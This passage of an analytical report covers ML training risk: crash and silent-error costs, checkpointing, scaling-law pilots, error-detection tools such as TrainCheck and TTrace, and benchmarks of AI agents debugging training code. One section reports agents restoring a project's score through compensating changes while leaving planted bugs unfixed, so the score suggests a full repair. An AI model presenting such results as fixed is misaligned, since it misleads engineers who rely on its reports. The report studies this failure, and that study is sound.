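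People carried out about a third of the restarts during the training of OPT-175B (2022), but they had much less to do after a crash when Meta trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

The Llama 3 crashes were also cheap relative to the run. The cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. At $2 an hour per chip, 54 days on 16,384 chips cost about $42 million, so the lost time cost at most $4.2 million, or about $9,000 per interruption. A silent error unnoticed for two weeks would have cost more than twice as much as all 466 interruptions.

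The longest rollback in the recent K2-Horizon run discarded less than 1% of the planned training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 without any rollbacks, using 2.8 million chip-hours that it valued at $5.6 million.

Some runs finish without crashing but produce a model that performs poorly. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but had delayed the release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from bugs and how much from poor design choices, and Meta did not publish the cost. Checkpoints are little help here, because a team that doesn't know when the trouble began can't tell which checkpoint is good.

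Public records probably make large runs look safer than they are. Companies publish logs and technical reports mainly for models they release, and they have little reason to describe an expensive run they abandoned.

### How engineers limit the damage

Checkpoints limit the cost of a crash, but saving one can also interrupt training. If each save pauses the run for a time *δ* and failures come on average a time *M* apart, the best interval between saves is roughly

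√(2*δM*)

John Young's 1974 approximation estimates how often a run should save its progress to lose the least time. Llama 3's training run failed unexpectedly about every three hours. If each save pauses training for 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes, and the pauses and the work repeated after failures together take up about 7% of the run. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, the best interval falls to about four minutes and the lost time rises to about 23%. Teams with very large clusters therefore have to make saving faster, for example by copying the model to nearby memory first and writing it to disk while training continues.

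Checkpoints do nothing about a bad recipe. To test one, engineers train a series of pilot models, each larger than the last, and extrapolate from the results. The usual method is to fit a curve called a scaling law, which relates the loss *L* to the compute *K* used in training:

*L*(*K*) = *aK*^(−*b*) + *L*₀

Here *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *a* and *b* describe how quickly the loss approaches it. The engineers estimate all three from the pilots and then calculate the large run's expected loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. For a run as expensive as Grok 4's, a pilot of that size would cost about $49,000.

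Ted Moskovitz, who heads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Part of that job is reducing uncertainty before the company spends the compute, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

Suppose a large run costs *C*, and a pilot costs a fraction *f* of that and lowers the chance of ruining the large run by *r*. The pilot costs *fC* and saves *rC* on average, so it is worthwhile whenever *r* is greater than *f*, whatever the large run costs. A pilot that costs 1% of a $490 million run has to lower the risk of ruin by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Engineers can therefore afford many very small pilots but only a few large ones.

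Engineers can also use the curve during the large run. If the loss stays above the prediction, something may be wrong even though nothing has crashed. This comparison can reveal some silent errors, but only those that affect the large run differently from the pilots. If the same faulty program prepared the data for both, the fault also affected the pilots' losses, so the large run will match the prediction. A model can also reach the predicted loss and still disappoint its users.

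Engineers can also split the large run itself into stages and test the model after each one. Meta increased the length of text that Llama 3 could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 128,000 in six stages. It moved to the next length only after the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could find a piece of information anywhere in a text of the current length. A fault in this part of the training would probably have shown up within one stage.

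Laboratories can also protect a large run by changing as little as possible. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with the largest runs may keep to recipes they have already tried, because a failed gamble costs them many times more than it costs a smaller laboratory. This caution makes AI models' difficulty with unfamiliar code matter less, because a cautious laboratory's largest runs will use less of that code than its experiments do.

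### Faults that appear only at scale

Some faults are too rare for a pilot to reveal. If a fault occurs at an average rate of *λ* per chip-hour, the probability that a pilot lasting *H* chip-hours encounters it at least once is 1 − *e*^(−*λH*). Llama 3's run averaged one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a three-day pilot on 64 chips would have about a 9% chance of being interrupted. Six of Llama 3's interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The same pilot would have about a 1 in 770 chance of an interruption from that cause.

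OpenAI ran into a software fault of this kind while training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Members of the team described it in a video discussion that April. They had seen several problems that seemed to have different causes, and they voted on the most likely explanation. The cause was one of the least popular candidates, a bug in the PyTorch function that adds up a list of numbers. The bug affected only certain data and occurred so rarely that the team could easily have dismissed it as a hardware fault. Fixing it solved all the problems.

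A longer pilot on the same kind of data might have caught this bug, since it depended on the data rather than on the number of chips. But a short test of the addition function would almost certainly have missed it. The human engineers had all the logs and a great deal of experience, and most of them still backed the wrong explanation.

Other faults depend on the size of the model or on how long training has run. One of the K2 team's data mixtures, for example, looked best at 1.5 billion parameters and worst at 32 billion. Such a reversal is particularly awkward because the small pilot produces a clear but wrong result. The only protection is to repeat the comparison at several sizes and see whether the ranking changes, as the K2 team did.

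The loss spike near step 199,555 of the K2-Horizon run came 44% of the way through the first phase. A trial of the full model that stopped after 1% of that phase's steps would have ended about 195,000 steps before the spike. Testing for problems that late can cost nearly as much as the run, so engineers mostly rely on monitoring and restarts instead.

Adding chips can also cause faults. The chips training a model must exchange results at each step, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others, and a network that works with 500 chips may not work with 50,000. Engineers usually notice these faults quickly because they stop or slow the run. The dangerous faults are silent and occur only in large runs, so pilot runs can't reveal them and the large run triggers no alarm.

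### How much of the work carries high stakes

AI laboratories spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Total spending was about $5 billion at OpenAI, $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, so the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes.

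The estimates are rough. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D spending from stock market filings, but estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, an assumed chip price and an assumed efficiency. One video model has a large effect on MiniMax's figure, and leaving that model's family out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2%.

The rest of the money pays for small, safe experiments, but also for generating training data, for models that the company never releases and for what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run and can themselves be large. It would also include the spending on a failed frontier run, because no released model came out of it. The share of spending on final runs is therefore a low estimate of the share spent on high-stakes work, which nobody outside the laboratories knows.

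Experiments may be taking a growing share of the compute used to develop models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. However, Epoch AI expects the final runs of later flagship models to grow again.

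Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If final runs took even the lowest of the three shares above, they would have cost more than $400 million in those six months. Spending has risen quickly since, reaching nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

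Much useful research needs very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the resources used to develop 36 improvements to training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. At October's price, eight chips cost about $530 a day, so an agent could run them for more than four months before spending $71,000, the amount at which paying a person to review its work became worthwhile in the earlier example. Some of the other projects were much more expensive, and Barnett found that the compute needed for the demanding ones has doubled every year.

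A cheap experiment can put an expensive run at risk, though. Suppose a silent error in a $50,000 pilot makes a poor data mixture look good, and the laboratory then uses that mixture in a $490 million run. Repeating the comparison at larger sizes lowers this risk because the error has to go undetected every time, which is most likely when all the pilots share the same faulty code. So an agent that works only on cheap experiments may still need careful checking if its results feed into an expensive decision.

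Compute spending is also a poor guide to where engineers spend their time. In OpenAI's discussion of GPT-4.5, Sam Altman said the model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. Alex Paino, who worked on the run, thought five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4. Both runs would be expensive to ruin, but the company had already solved most of the problems in the older one. New large runs need many people partly because failure is expensive, but also because so much about them is still unknown.

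Few training runs are high-stakes. If a laboratory spent $4.5 billion on experiments costing $100,000 each, it would run 45,000 of them, compared with perhaps a handful of final runs. In practice, runs vary enormously in size, but most must still be small enough that a company could afford to lose them. The stakes are high mainly when engineers launch and supervise a few very large runs, and when they do the experiments used to decide how to train them. This is a small part of ML engineering by number of runs, but probably a larger part of the work at the few companies that train frontier models.

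## How silent errors arise and what automatic checks catch

Silent errors cost more the longer they go unnoticed, and engineers still look for them mainly by watching the loss. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced the causes of 88 silent errors collected from bug reports, forums and accounts of large training runs. Users' own code and the frameworks that run the training each caused 32% of the errors. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, compilers 8% and other factors 4%. But 70 of the 88 errors came from the public issue pages of software projects, where people have less reason to report mistakes in their own code, so the sample probably underrepresents errors in users' own code.

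### Where silent errors come from

Some errors begin in the data and labels. A program that trains a model on several texts at once pads the shorter ones with a special token and leaves that token out of the loss. If the padding token has the same ID as the end-of-text token, the program leaves out both, and the model isn't trained to stop. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes this fault in its notes on a 2024 talk. It would produce the same symptom as the Amazon case mentioned earlier.

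One missing line of training code can cause a silent error. Each step calculates a gradient, the set of adjustments that would reduce the loss, and PyTorch adds it to any gradient already in memory. If the engineer forgets to clear the old gradient, every step also repeats the adjustments from earlier steps, and training becomes unstable but keeps running.

Training a model on many chips adds another source of error, because copies of the same parameters on different chips can stop matching. In 2022, Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used ML software, helped train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 chips. The engineers split most layers across several chips but kept a full copy of some small layers on each. These copies should have stayed identical, but because of a bug in the optimiser, the program limited the size of their gradients on the first chip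 only, and the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the team noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating something else.

Compilers rewrite an engineer's program into a faster one that should give the same results. PyTorch's compiler saves time by reusing its earlier work when nothing relevant has changed. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that steps through a list and should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiler failed to track the program's position in the list, so the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5.

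Even if the software is correct, chips can introduce errors through silent data corruption, as they did in Llama 3's training. This corruption can come from manufacturing defects or ageing parts, and may occur only at certain temperatures or loads. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory but not the calculations. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped single bits while training a small language model. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. Flips while the gradient was being calculated did the most damage, sometimes increasing the gradient's size from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

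### The gradient accumulation bug

One silent error in widely used training software was a mistake in calculating an average. Large batches often don't fit in a chip's memory, so engineers use gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients and then changes the parameters once. The result should be the same as processing the large batch all at once.

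Suppose that one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The faulty code averaged the two batch means instead:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

Nothing crashes, and 3.0 is a believable loss. The gradient comes from the same average, so the bug also affects training. Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short texts. The two formulas give the same result when all batches have the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length would not reveal the bug.

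*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), by the two brothers behind the training software Unsloth, publicised the bug on 15 October 2024. They credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it the week before their report. The brothers trained on 16 texts per step, divided into small batches in different ways, and the loss was higher when there were more batches. More precise arithmetic didn't help, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up as the program added the gradients. When the brothers removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the fault had to be in the division.

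They also argued that the fault always raises the loss, but they assumed in their proof that every text has the same total loss. If the long batch in the example had a mean loss of 4 and the short one a mean loss of 2, the correct average would be 3.8 and the faulty one would still be 3.0. An engineer could mistake the lower loss caused by the bug for an improvement.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the next day that the bug affected the company's training program, the Trainer, and announced a fix. Someone had noticed the discrepancy three years earlier, but the correction took about a day once people knew the cause. Engineers can still make the same mistake when they write a custom loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the function has to use the total number of tokens, or the Trainer will divide the loss by the number of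 small batches.

### How common and how well hidden they are

An early study, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), found 77 silent bugs that users or developers had reproduced among 1,168 closed bug reports (6.6%) about Keras, the main programming interface to Google's TensorFlow library. In one, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the user saved it and loaded it again. Another resembled the gradient accumulation bug. Keras gave batches of different sizes equal weight when averaging their losses, so a batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9 produced a reported loss of 9.5 instead of 9.67. That bug changed only the reported loss, but about 30% of the 77 were wrong calculations, and many of those changed the model's results.

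A more recent figure for PyTorch is higher. Its developers gave 296 problems high priority in the year to April 2025. Li and colleagues found that 57 of them, or 19.2%, were silent errors in compiled models, almost as many as the 58 compiler crashes. The PyTorch figure covers only problems that developers considered serious, so it doesn't show that silent errors have become three times as common. One such silent error kept OLMo, an openly published language model, from training properly.

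Li and colleagues also tried five existing tools that test compilers automatically, which together found 33.8% of the silent bugs in a benchmark. The tools missed every bug in the stage where the compiler works out what the program does, which includes reusing earlier work. Such tools mostly run each compiled program once, but a reuse bug appears only when the program runs repeatedly.

Faulty chips are harder to study because cloud companies take them out of service. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. Early in a language model's training, the loss was practically identical on both, although the parameters diverged. The researchers then trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting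 models were about as accurate as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

Most silent data corruption may therefore be harmless, but harmful errors have many chances to occur in a large run. Google estimated that it encountered silent data corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models. All these counts leave out errors that nobody has found.

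### Rules learned from healthy runs

Alarms based on the loss catch few silent errors. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real ones and tried several methods that monitor the loss, accuracy and gradient size. Together, these methods caught two, and in both the model had stopped learning.

A more direct approach is to check whether the program does what a training program should. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a tool whose developers listed common faults and wrote a check for each. Such checks take a lot of work to maintain because training software changes constantly. TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, automatically infers the rules that a training program should follow.

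TrainCheck infers rules from small programs that already work, such as official tutorials. In the published tests, it ran these programs for up to 100 steps on at most four chips, recording function calls and a short fingerprint of each group of parameters. It then generates candidate rules from a few templates: two groups of parameters should stay equal, one event should happen during another, or certain calls should come in a fixed order. For each rule, it searches for a condition that separates the places in the records where the rule holds from those where it fails, and discards the rule if there is no such condition. Engineers then attach a selection of the rules, about 100 in the tests, to the run they want to protect, and TrainCheck checks them during the run.

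The BLOOM bug shows why the conditions matter. One rule is that parameters on different chips should be equal. In a healthy run of this kind, the rule fails 38 times for every time it holds, because the program splits most layers across chips. A method that kept only rules that are usually true would discard it. TrainCheck found that the rule holds for layers the program marks as unsplit, and it needed only two chips to learn this. When the researchers reproduced the bug, TrainCheck detected it at the third step, one step after it took effect.

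TrainCheck caught 18 of the 20 errors, all within one step of the fault taking effect. Its alarms pointed to the exact cause in 10 cases and close to it in the other eight. It also helped find six previously unknown bugs. In one, a user had adapted a program to run on several chips, and the model stopped learning. The software that spread the model across the chips had made new copies of the parameters, but the optimiser was still set to update the originals.

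On 63 programs without known bugs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it had learned from two or three. It did worse on the user's stalled model, where 48 of 100 alarms were irrelevant. TrainCheck had learned its rules from a different type of model, and some required settings or functions that the user's model didn't need. The researchers dismissed the irrelevant alarms quickly because many were near-duplicates.

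The checks usually slowed training by less than 2%, though a toy program took 60% longer. The tests used at most eight chips, so the slowdown on thousands is uncertain. A 2% slowdown on a run like Llama 3's would cost about $840,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A silent error that lasted two weeks would cost $11 million, so the checks would pay for themselves if they had more than about an 8% chance of preventing such an error.

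The two errors that TrainCheck missed were a wrong count of training steps, which ended the run early, and a fault in saving the model. It also can't follow code that the PyTorch compiler has rewritten, or code in lower-level languages, so it would probably miss many compiler bugs. Because it stores fingerprints of numbers rather than the numbers themselves, it can't detect unreasonably large ones. It also needs examples of the feature it is checking, and these can be scarce. One of the 18 errors involved a design that splits a model into specialised parts, and only one of 15 available tutorials for that software used it.

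Such checks would make it safer to leave expensive runs to an agent. But the 90% detection rate is weak evidence about other kinds of mistake, because all 20 test errors involved software that behaved incorrectly. TrainCheck isn't meant to detect poor choices, such as a bad learning rate.

Few teams seem to use such checks yet. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a March 2026 talk about TrainCheck, Jiang and Huang (2026) said that the monitoring of AI training still lagged behind its importance. They have a tool to promote, but other evidence also suggests that teams rely heavily on the loss.

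### Comparison with a trusted run

Engineers can also run a simpler program that they trust and compare the results. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, do this for distributed training, using a version of the program that runs on one chip. The two programs won't match exactly even if both are correct. Chips round every result, and splitting the work changes the order of the calculations, so the rounding errors differ. TTrace therefore has to work out how much difference to allow:

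1. TTrace runs the trusted program twice, changing the inputs slightly the second time, by about the size of a rounding error. The gap between the two runs shows how much difference rounding can cause in each layer.
2. The engineer marks how the distributed program divides each layer among the chips.
3. Both programs start with the same parameters and data and train for one step. TTrace records the outputs and gradients of each layer.
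4. TTrace joins the pieces from the different chips and calculates the relative difference ‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖, where *A* is the trusted result, *B* is the distributed result and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the difference is much larger than rounding can explain, there is probably a bug.
5. To locate the bug, TTrace gives each layer the same inputs in both programs, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

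Comparing a distributed program with a trusted one can reveal bugs because rounding errors grow slowly. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the model, the expected difference in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers before it. In their measurements, a correct distributed program differed from the trusted one by about the size of a single rounding error. The differences were about 100 times as large in two programs with bugs, so it is easy to set a threshold that separates the two cases.

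TTrace found all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced in Nvidia's Megatron-LM training framework and a related library, plus three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. One of the known bugs took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to move the loss 3% away from its correct value, but TTrace found it in 54 seconds. Engineers need to add fewer than 10 lines of code, plus notes on how the program divides each layer. They can use TTrace before the real run starts, so it doesn't slow the run down.

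A test that lasts one step can't detect a fault that appears later, though. The trusted program also runs on a single chip, which can't hold a large model. Engineers can test a smaller version of the model, keep part of it in ordinary computer memory, which is slow, or let the trusted program use a few distributed methods that they have already checked.

Checks for faulty chips can compare results exactly, because two healthy chips that do the same calculations in the same order get identical results. Repeating every calculation would double the computation needed for training. A method that needs less computation adds rows and columns of totals to the matrices that the chip multiplies and checks that they still add up afterwards, but Ma and colleagues found it unreliable. They suggest having one spare group of chips repeat a different group's work at each step. In a run with 100 groups,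 this would add about 1% to the computation and check each group once every 100 steps. A chip that fails only occasionally could go undetected for much longer.

Altenbernd and colleagues instead repeat a step only when the parameter update looks suspicious. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but the faults were simulated and each model trained on a single chip. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective chips from a large cluster at ByteDance. In their experience, standard hardware tests miss over 60% of defective chips, because many chips fail only on particular data. Their system reruns the exact work that triggered the failure, on the same data, and has dealt with 40 incidents at the company. It finds the faulty chip only after someone suspects a problem.

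### When there is nothing to compare with

How easily engineers can find a standard to check against depends on where the error comes from:

| Source of the error | Possible standard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | The same calculation on a healthy chip | The fault occurs only occasionally |
| Compiler | The original program | The test never triggers the fault |
| Distributed training | The same model on one chip | The model doesn't fit, or both versions share a fault |
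| Training code | Working programs of the same kind | The method is new, or the examples share the fault |
| Data and labels | Usually only the engineer's intention | Nobody has written the intention down |

A faulty standard is worse than no standard, because it makes the error look normal. TrainCheck learned some of its rules from Hugging Face's official examples. Before October 2024, those examples could have contained the faulty average, and TrainCheck would have had no basis for flagging it. TTrace gives both programs the same data, so if the labels are wrong, both produce the same wrong result.

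Sometimes the correct result depends on what the engineer wants. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, lets customers average over tokens or over whole texts. It recommends averaging over tokens for ordinary training on examples, and over texts for some methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another. If each small batch in the gradient accumulation example contains one text, then 3.0 is the correct average over texts. Because the same line of code can be right for one project and wrong for another, no check can identify it as a bug without information about the purpose of the run.

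According to Jiang and colleagues, when Bloomberg's engineers trained the language model BloombergGPT, they wrongly applied weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, to all of them. A program can make this mistake consistently on every chip and at every step, so comparing chips or repeating calculations would not expose it.

Human engineers and AI agents both face this problem, and neither can solve it just by reading the code more carefully. An engineer who helped plan the run has an advantage over an agent that sees only the program, because the engineer knows the plan, but the company can give the agent the plan too. With a new method, there may be no right answer to write down, and then both have to rely on pilot runs and indirect signs.

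Agents could make trusted comparisons more common, because they can write a slow, simple version of a program with little effort to check the fast one. But if the same agent writes both versions, it may misunderstand the task the same way twice, as a person might. Having a different person or model write the second version from a written specification would be safer. This still wouldn't catch mislabelled data, which a person or agent has to find by reading samples and judging whether the labels are right.

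## How well AI agents find bugs in training code

Automatic checks cover only the kinds of fault their developers planned for. A coding agent can read the program, infer what the engineer probably meant and run experiments to check for suspected bugs. In 2026 the best agents fixed most bugs planted one at a time in small ML projects, and most of a set of real bugs that had delayed OpenAI's researchers. When a program had several bugs, the agents usually left some unfixed. It is unclear whether people would have done better, because most of the tests had no human participants.

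### Real bugs from OpenAI's experiments

GPT-6 Astra's score of 78% on 41 real bugs, mentioned earlier, comes from OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The exact score, 78.05%, corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the success rate on similar ones could be from about 63% to 88%.

Six of the test's tasks resemble the search for a silent error. The model has to rediscover misbehaving AI models or faulty training environments that OpenAI found in real experiments, with no hint of what to look for.

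OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the test in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship at the time, and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Astra improved on Sol two months later. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the less capable members of Astra's family, scored slightly below their GPT-5.6 predecessors, so newer models are not always better. Astra's September score predates GPT-6.2 Astra.

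Astra's score is still below the level that OpenAI would treat as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement, one of the risk levels in its safety policy. OpenAI concludes that research debugging "remains not fully solved".

Models scored very low on an older OpenAI test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which used problems that had delayed the company's own projects. OpenAI dropped the test in July, partly because a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The low scores were therefore weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seemed. The rise from those scores to 78% on the newer test also exaggerates how much the models improved, both for this reason and because the two tests contain different problems.

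The newer test is biased in the other direction. OpenAI chose only bugs with known solutions, so the human success rate on all 41 is automatically 100%, and the test includes none that people failed to solve or never noticed. It measures how often an agent can repeat a search that a person has already completed. An agent that finds 32 such bugs might still save a company weeks of work.

### Planting bugs and checking them

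Wu and colleagues planted bugs in 22 ML repositories (a repository is the collection of files that makes up a project), so they knew exactly how many bugs there were and where. Each repository was written for a different contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts ML competitions, with tasks such as recognising whale calls, predicting taxi fares and working out who wrote a passage of fiction. Each has three versions with one, five and ten bugs, and a fourth, enlarged version with between 23 and 60.

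The method, called BuggyMLE, works as follows:

1. An AI agent explores a working project and makes damaging changes anywhere from the loading of the data to the final evaluation. The researchers set how many files and lines it has to change.
2. A program runs the damaged project. It accepts the changes only if the project crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If the changes fail this check, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.
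3. Another agent undoes the changes, starting with the most suspicious, until the original score returns. It then puts each change into the clean project by itself. A change that does no damage alone doesn't count as a bug.
4. The agent under test receives the damaged project, a description of the contest and the score that the clean version should reach. It can edit any file and run any command, but it can't see the original code.
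5. A full repair has to pass three checks. The score must be at least 99% of the original. The program must still use the parts that contained the bugs, so that the agent can't simply write a new program around them. Finally, another AI model looks at the site of every bug and judges whether the agent really fixed it.

Undoing all the changes brought every project back to within 0.007% of its original score, so these tasks have solutions, unlike some in OpenAI's older test. An ML practitioner reviewed 30 of the bugs, chosen at random, and thought 27 could plausibly occur in real projects.

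Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired more projects than any other model in the versions with one, five and about 50 bugs:

| Result for Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects fully repaired | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Individual bugs fixed | 95.5% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 54.9% |
| Average share of the original score recovered | 99.8% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 77.8% |

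The first row falls much faster than the second, mostly because an agent has more chances to miss a bug when a project has more of them. If an agent fixes each bug independently with probability *q*, it fixes all *n* bugs with probability *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.809 and *n* = 10, that gives 12%, close to the 13.6% that Opus 5.5 achieved. Opus 5.5 was also somewhat less likely to fix each bug when there were ten, but this explains less of the drop. To repair 90% of the ten-bug projects, it would have to fix about 99% of the bugs.

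The formula fails for the largest versions. It predicts almost no full repairs, but Opus 5.5 fully repaired two of the 22, so its failures there must cluster in particular projects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed far more of the individual bugs in these versions (86.3%) but fully repaired no project.

Which column matters most depends on the work. A newly written training program could have many bugs, while one that has run well for months and then goes wrong after an update may have one new bug, a case agents already handle very well.

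The size of the program may matter less than expected. Wu and colleagues also compared eight public coding benchmarks to find what predicts how often AI models succeed. The size and spread of the necessary change accounted for 76% of the variation between benchmarks, and the size of the codebase for only about 5%. This suggests that agents may do well on many silent errors in large training programs, because these often need only a small fix, such as adding one missing line. However, eight benchmarks are a small sample, and most test ordinary software work.

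### Faster improvement, and models left out

Each model tried each BuggyMLE task only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully repaired seven of the 22 projects that contained ten bugs each, and Opus 5.5 repaired three. With so few projects, Opus's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

The differences between generations are much larger. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, Sonnet 5 in June and Sonnet 5.5 in September.

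| Model | One-bug projects fully repaired | Bugs fixed in ten-bug projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 84.1% |

The settings differed. Sonnet 4.6 could read and write more text at a time but had fewer turns on the one-bug projects. These differences can hardly explain a fivefold increase in bugs fixed. Estimates of what agents miss go out of date quickly at this pace.

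The published scores probably understate what the best agents could do in November. Wu and colleagues didn't test any OpenAI models or Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. They also turned off extended thinking in the Claude models they did test, which seems likely to matter for debugging because those models couldn't reason at length before acting.

### When the score recovers but the bugs remain

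Opus 5.5 brought 14 of the 22 ten-bug projects back to at least 99% of their original score, but fully repaired only three of those 14. An engineer who looked only at the score would have thought the other 11 were fully repaired too.

This happens because a strong model can make up for a bug by improving something else. On ten of the projects with ten bugs each, Opus 5.5's version ranked above the clean original in the contest. A Kaggle competitor would have no reason to care about the bugs that remained.

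A missed bug matters more if the small project is a pilot for something larger. One of the planted bugs made a program train on only every fourth document. If an agent missed this bug but recovered the lost accuracy by tuning another setting, the pilot's score would look right, but a large run with the same code would still skip three quarters of its data. The tuned setting also might not suit the larger model.

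Leftover bugs can also spoil research. If an experiment compares two training methods, a bug that affects only one of them can reverse the result. An agent that restores the score with a compensating change elsewhere makes the bug harder to see, so the restored score shouldn't be trusted.

Some of the planted bugs, however, are poor choices more than errors, such as discarding too many of the examples that belong to a common category. A human engineer might reasonably leave such a choice alone once the program performed well. The gap between restoring the score and repairing the bugs was also smaller in a larger experiment. On 190 other projects with changes in ten places, the older Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69% of its attempts and repaired the bugs in 53%. The size of the gap varies a good deal with the projects and how the researchers grade repairs, but it appeared in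 both experiments.

### Bugs that the validation score does not show

Nearly all BuggyMLE bugs are silent errors in the sense used so far, because crashes occur only in the largest versions. Wu and colleagues use "silent" more narrowly, for bugs that don't affect the validation score and damage only the predictions on the test data. They call a bug "visible" if it lowers the validation score, which the agent can see.

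In one silent case, the program wrote out its predictions with label numbers that were off by one. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. The researchers examined ten models' repairs bug by bug, and all ten models fixed a smaller share of the silent bugs than of the visible ones.

An agent can still find such a bug by reading the code. In a project that detects insults in online comments, the only bug added random noise to the final predictions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, noticed that the validation score was 0.804 when it should have been 0.809, treated the difference as the fault, and spent 43 turns adjusting settings without ever opening the file with the bug. A version of the same model that had been trained on planted bugs read that file, removed the noise and finished in 12 turns.

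Newer models are much better at fixing bugs in the code that writes out predictions. Sonnet 5 fixed 19% of them, compared with 69% for Sonnet 5.5 and 76% for Opus 5.5.

With visible bugs, the agents have the advantage of knowing what score to aim for, which engineers often don't. The same specially trained model used this well on the author-identification project, which had ten bugs. The project's loss was 0.885 and should have been 0.416. The model fixed seven bugs in a single turn, which helped bring the loss down to 0.429. It concluded from the remaining difference that there were more bugs, and then found the other three.

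Engineers have a target like this when a program has worked before, but usually not for a new training recipe. A scaling law fitted to pilot runs can predict the loss, but comparing against that prediction won't reveal a bug that was also in the pilot runs. Without a target, an agent has to decide for itself whether anything is wrong and when to stop looking. BuggyMLE is therefore better evidence of how well agents repair old programs than of how well they approve new ones.

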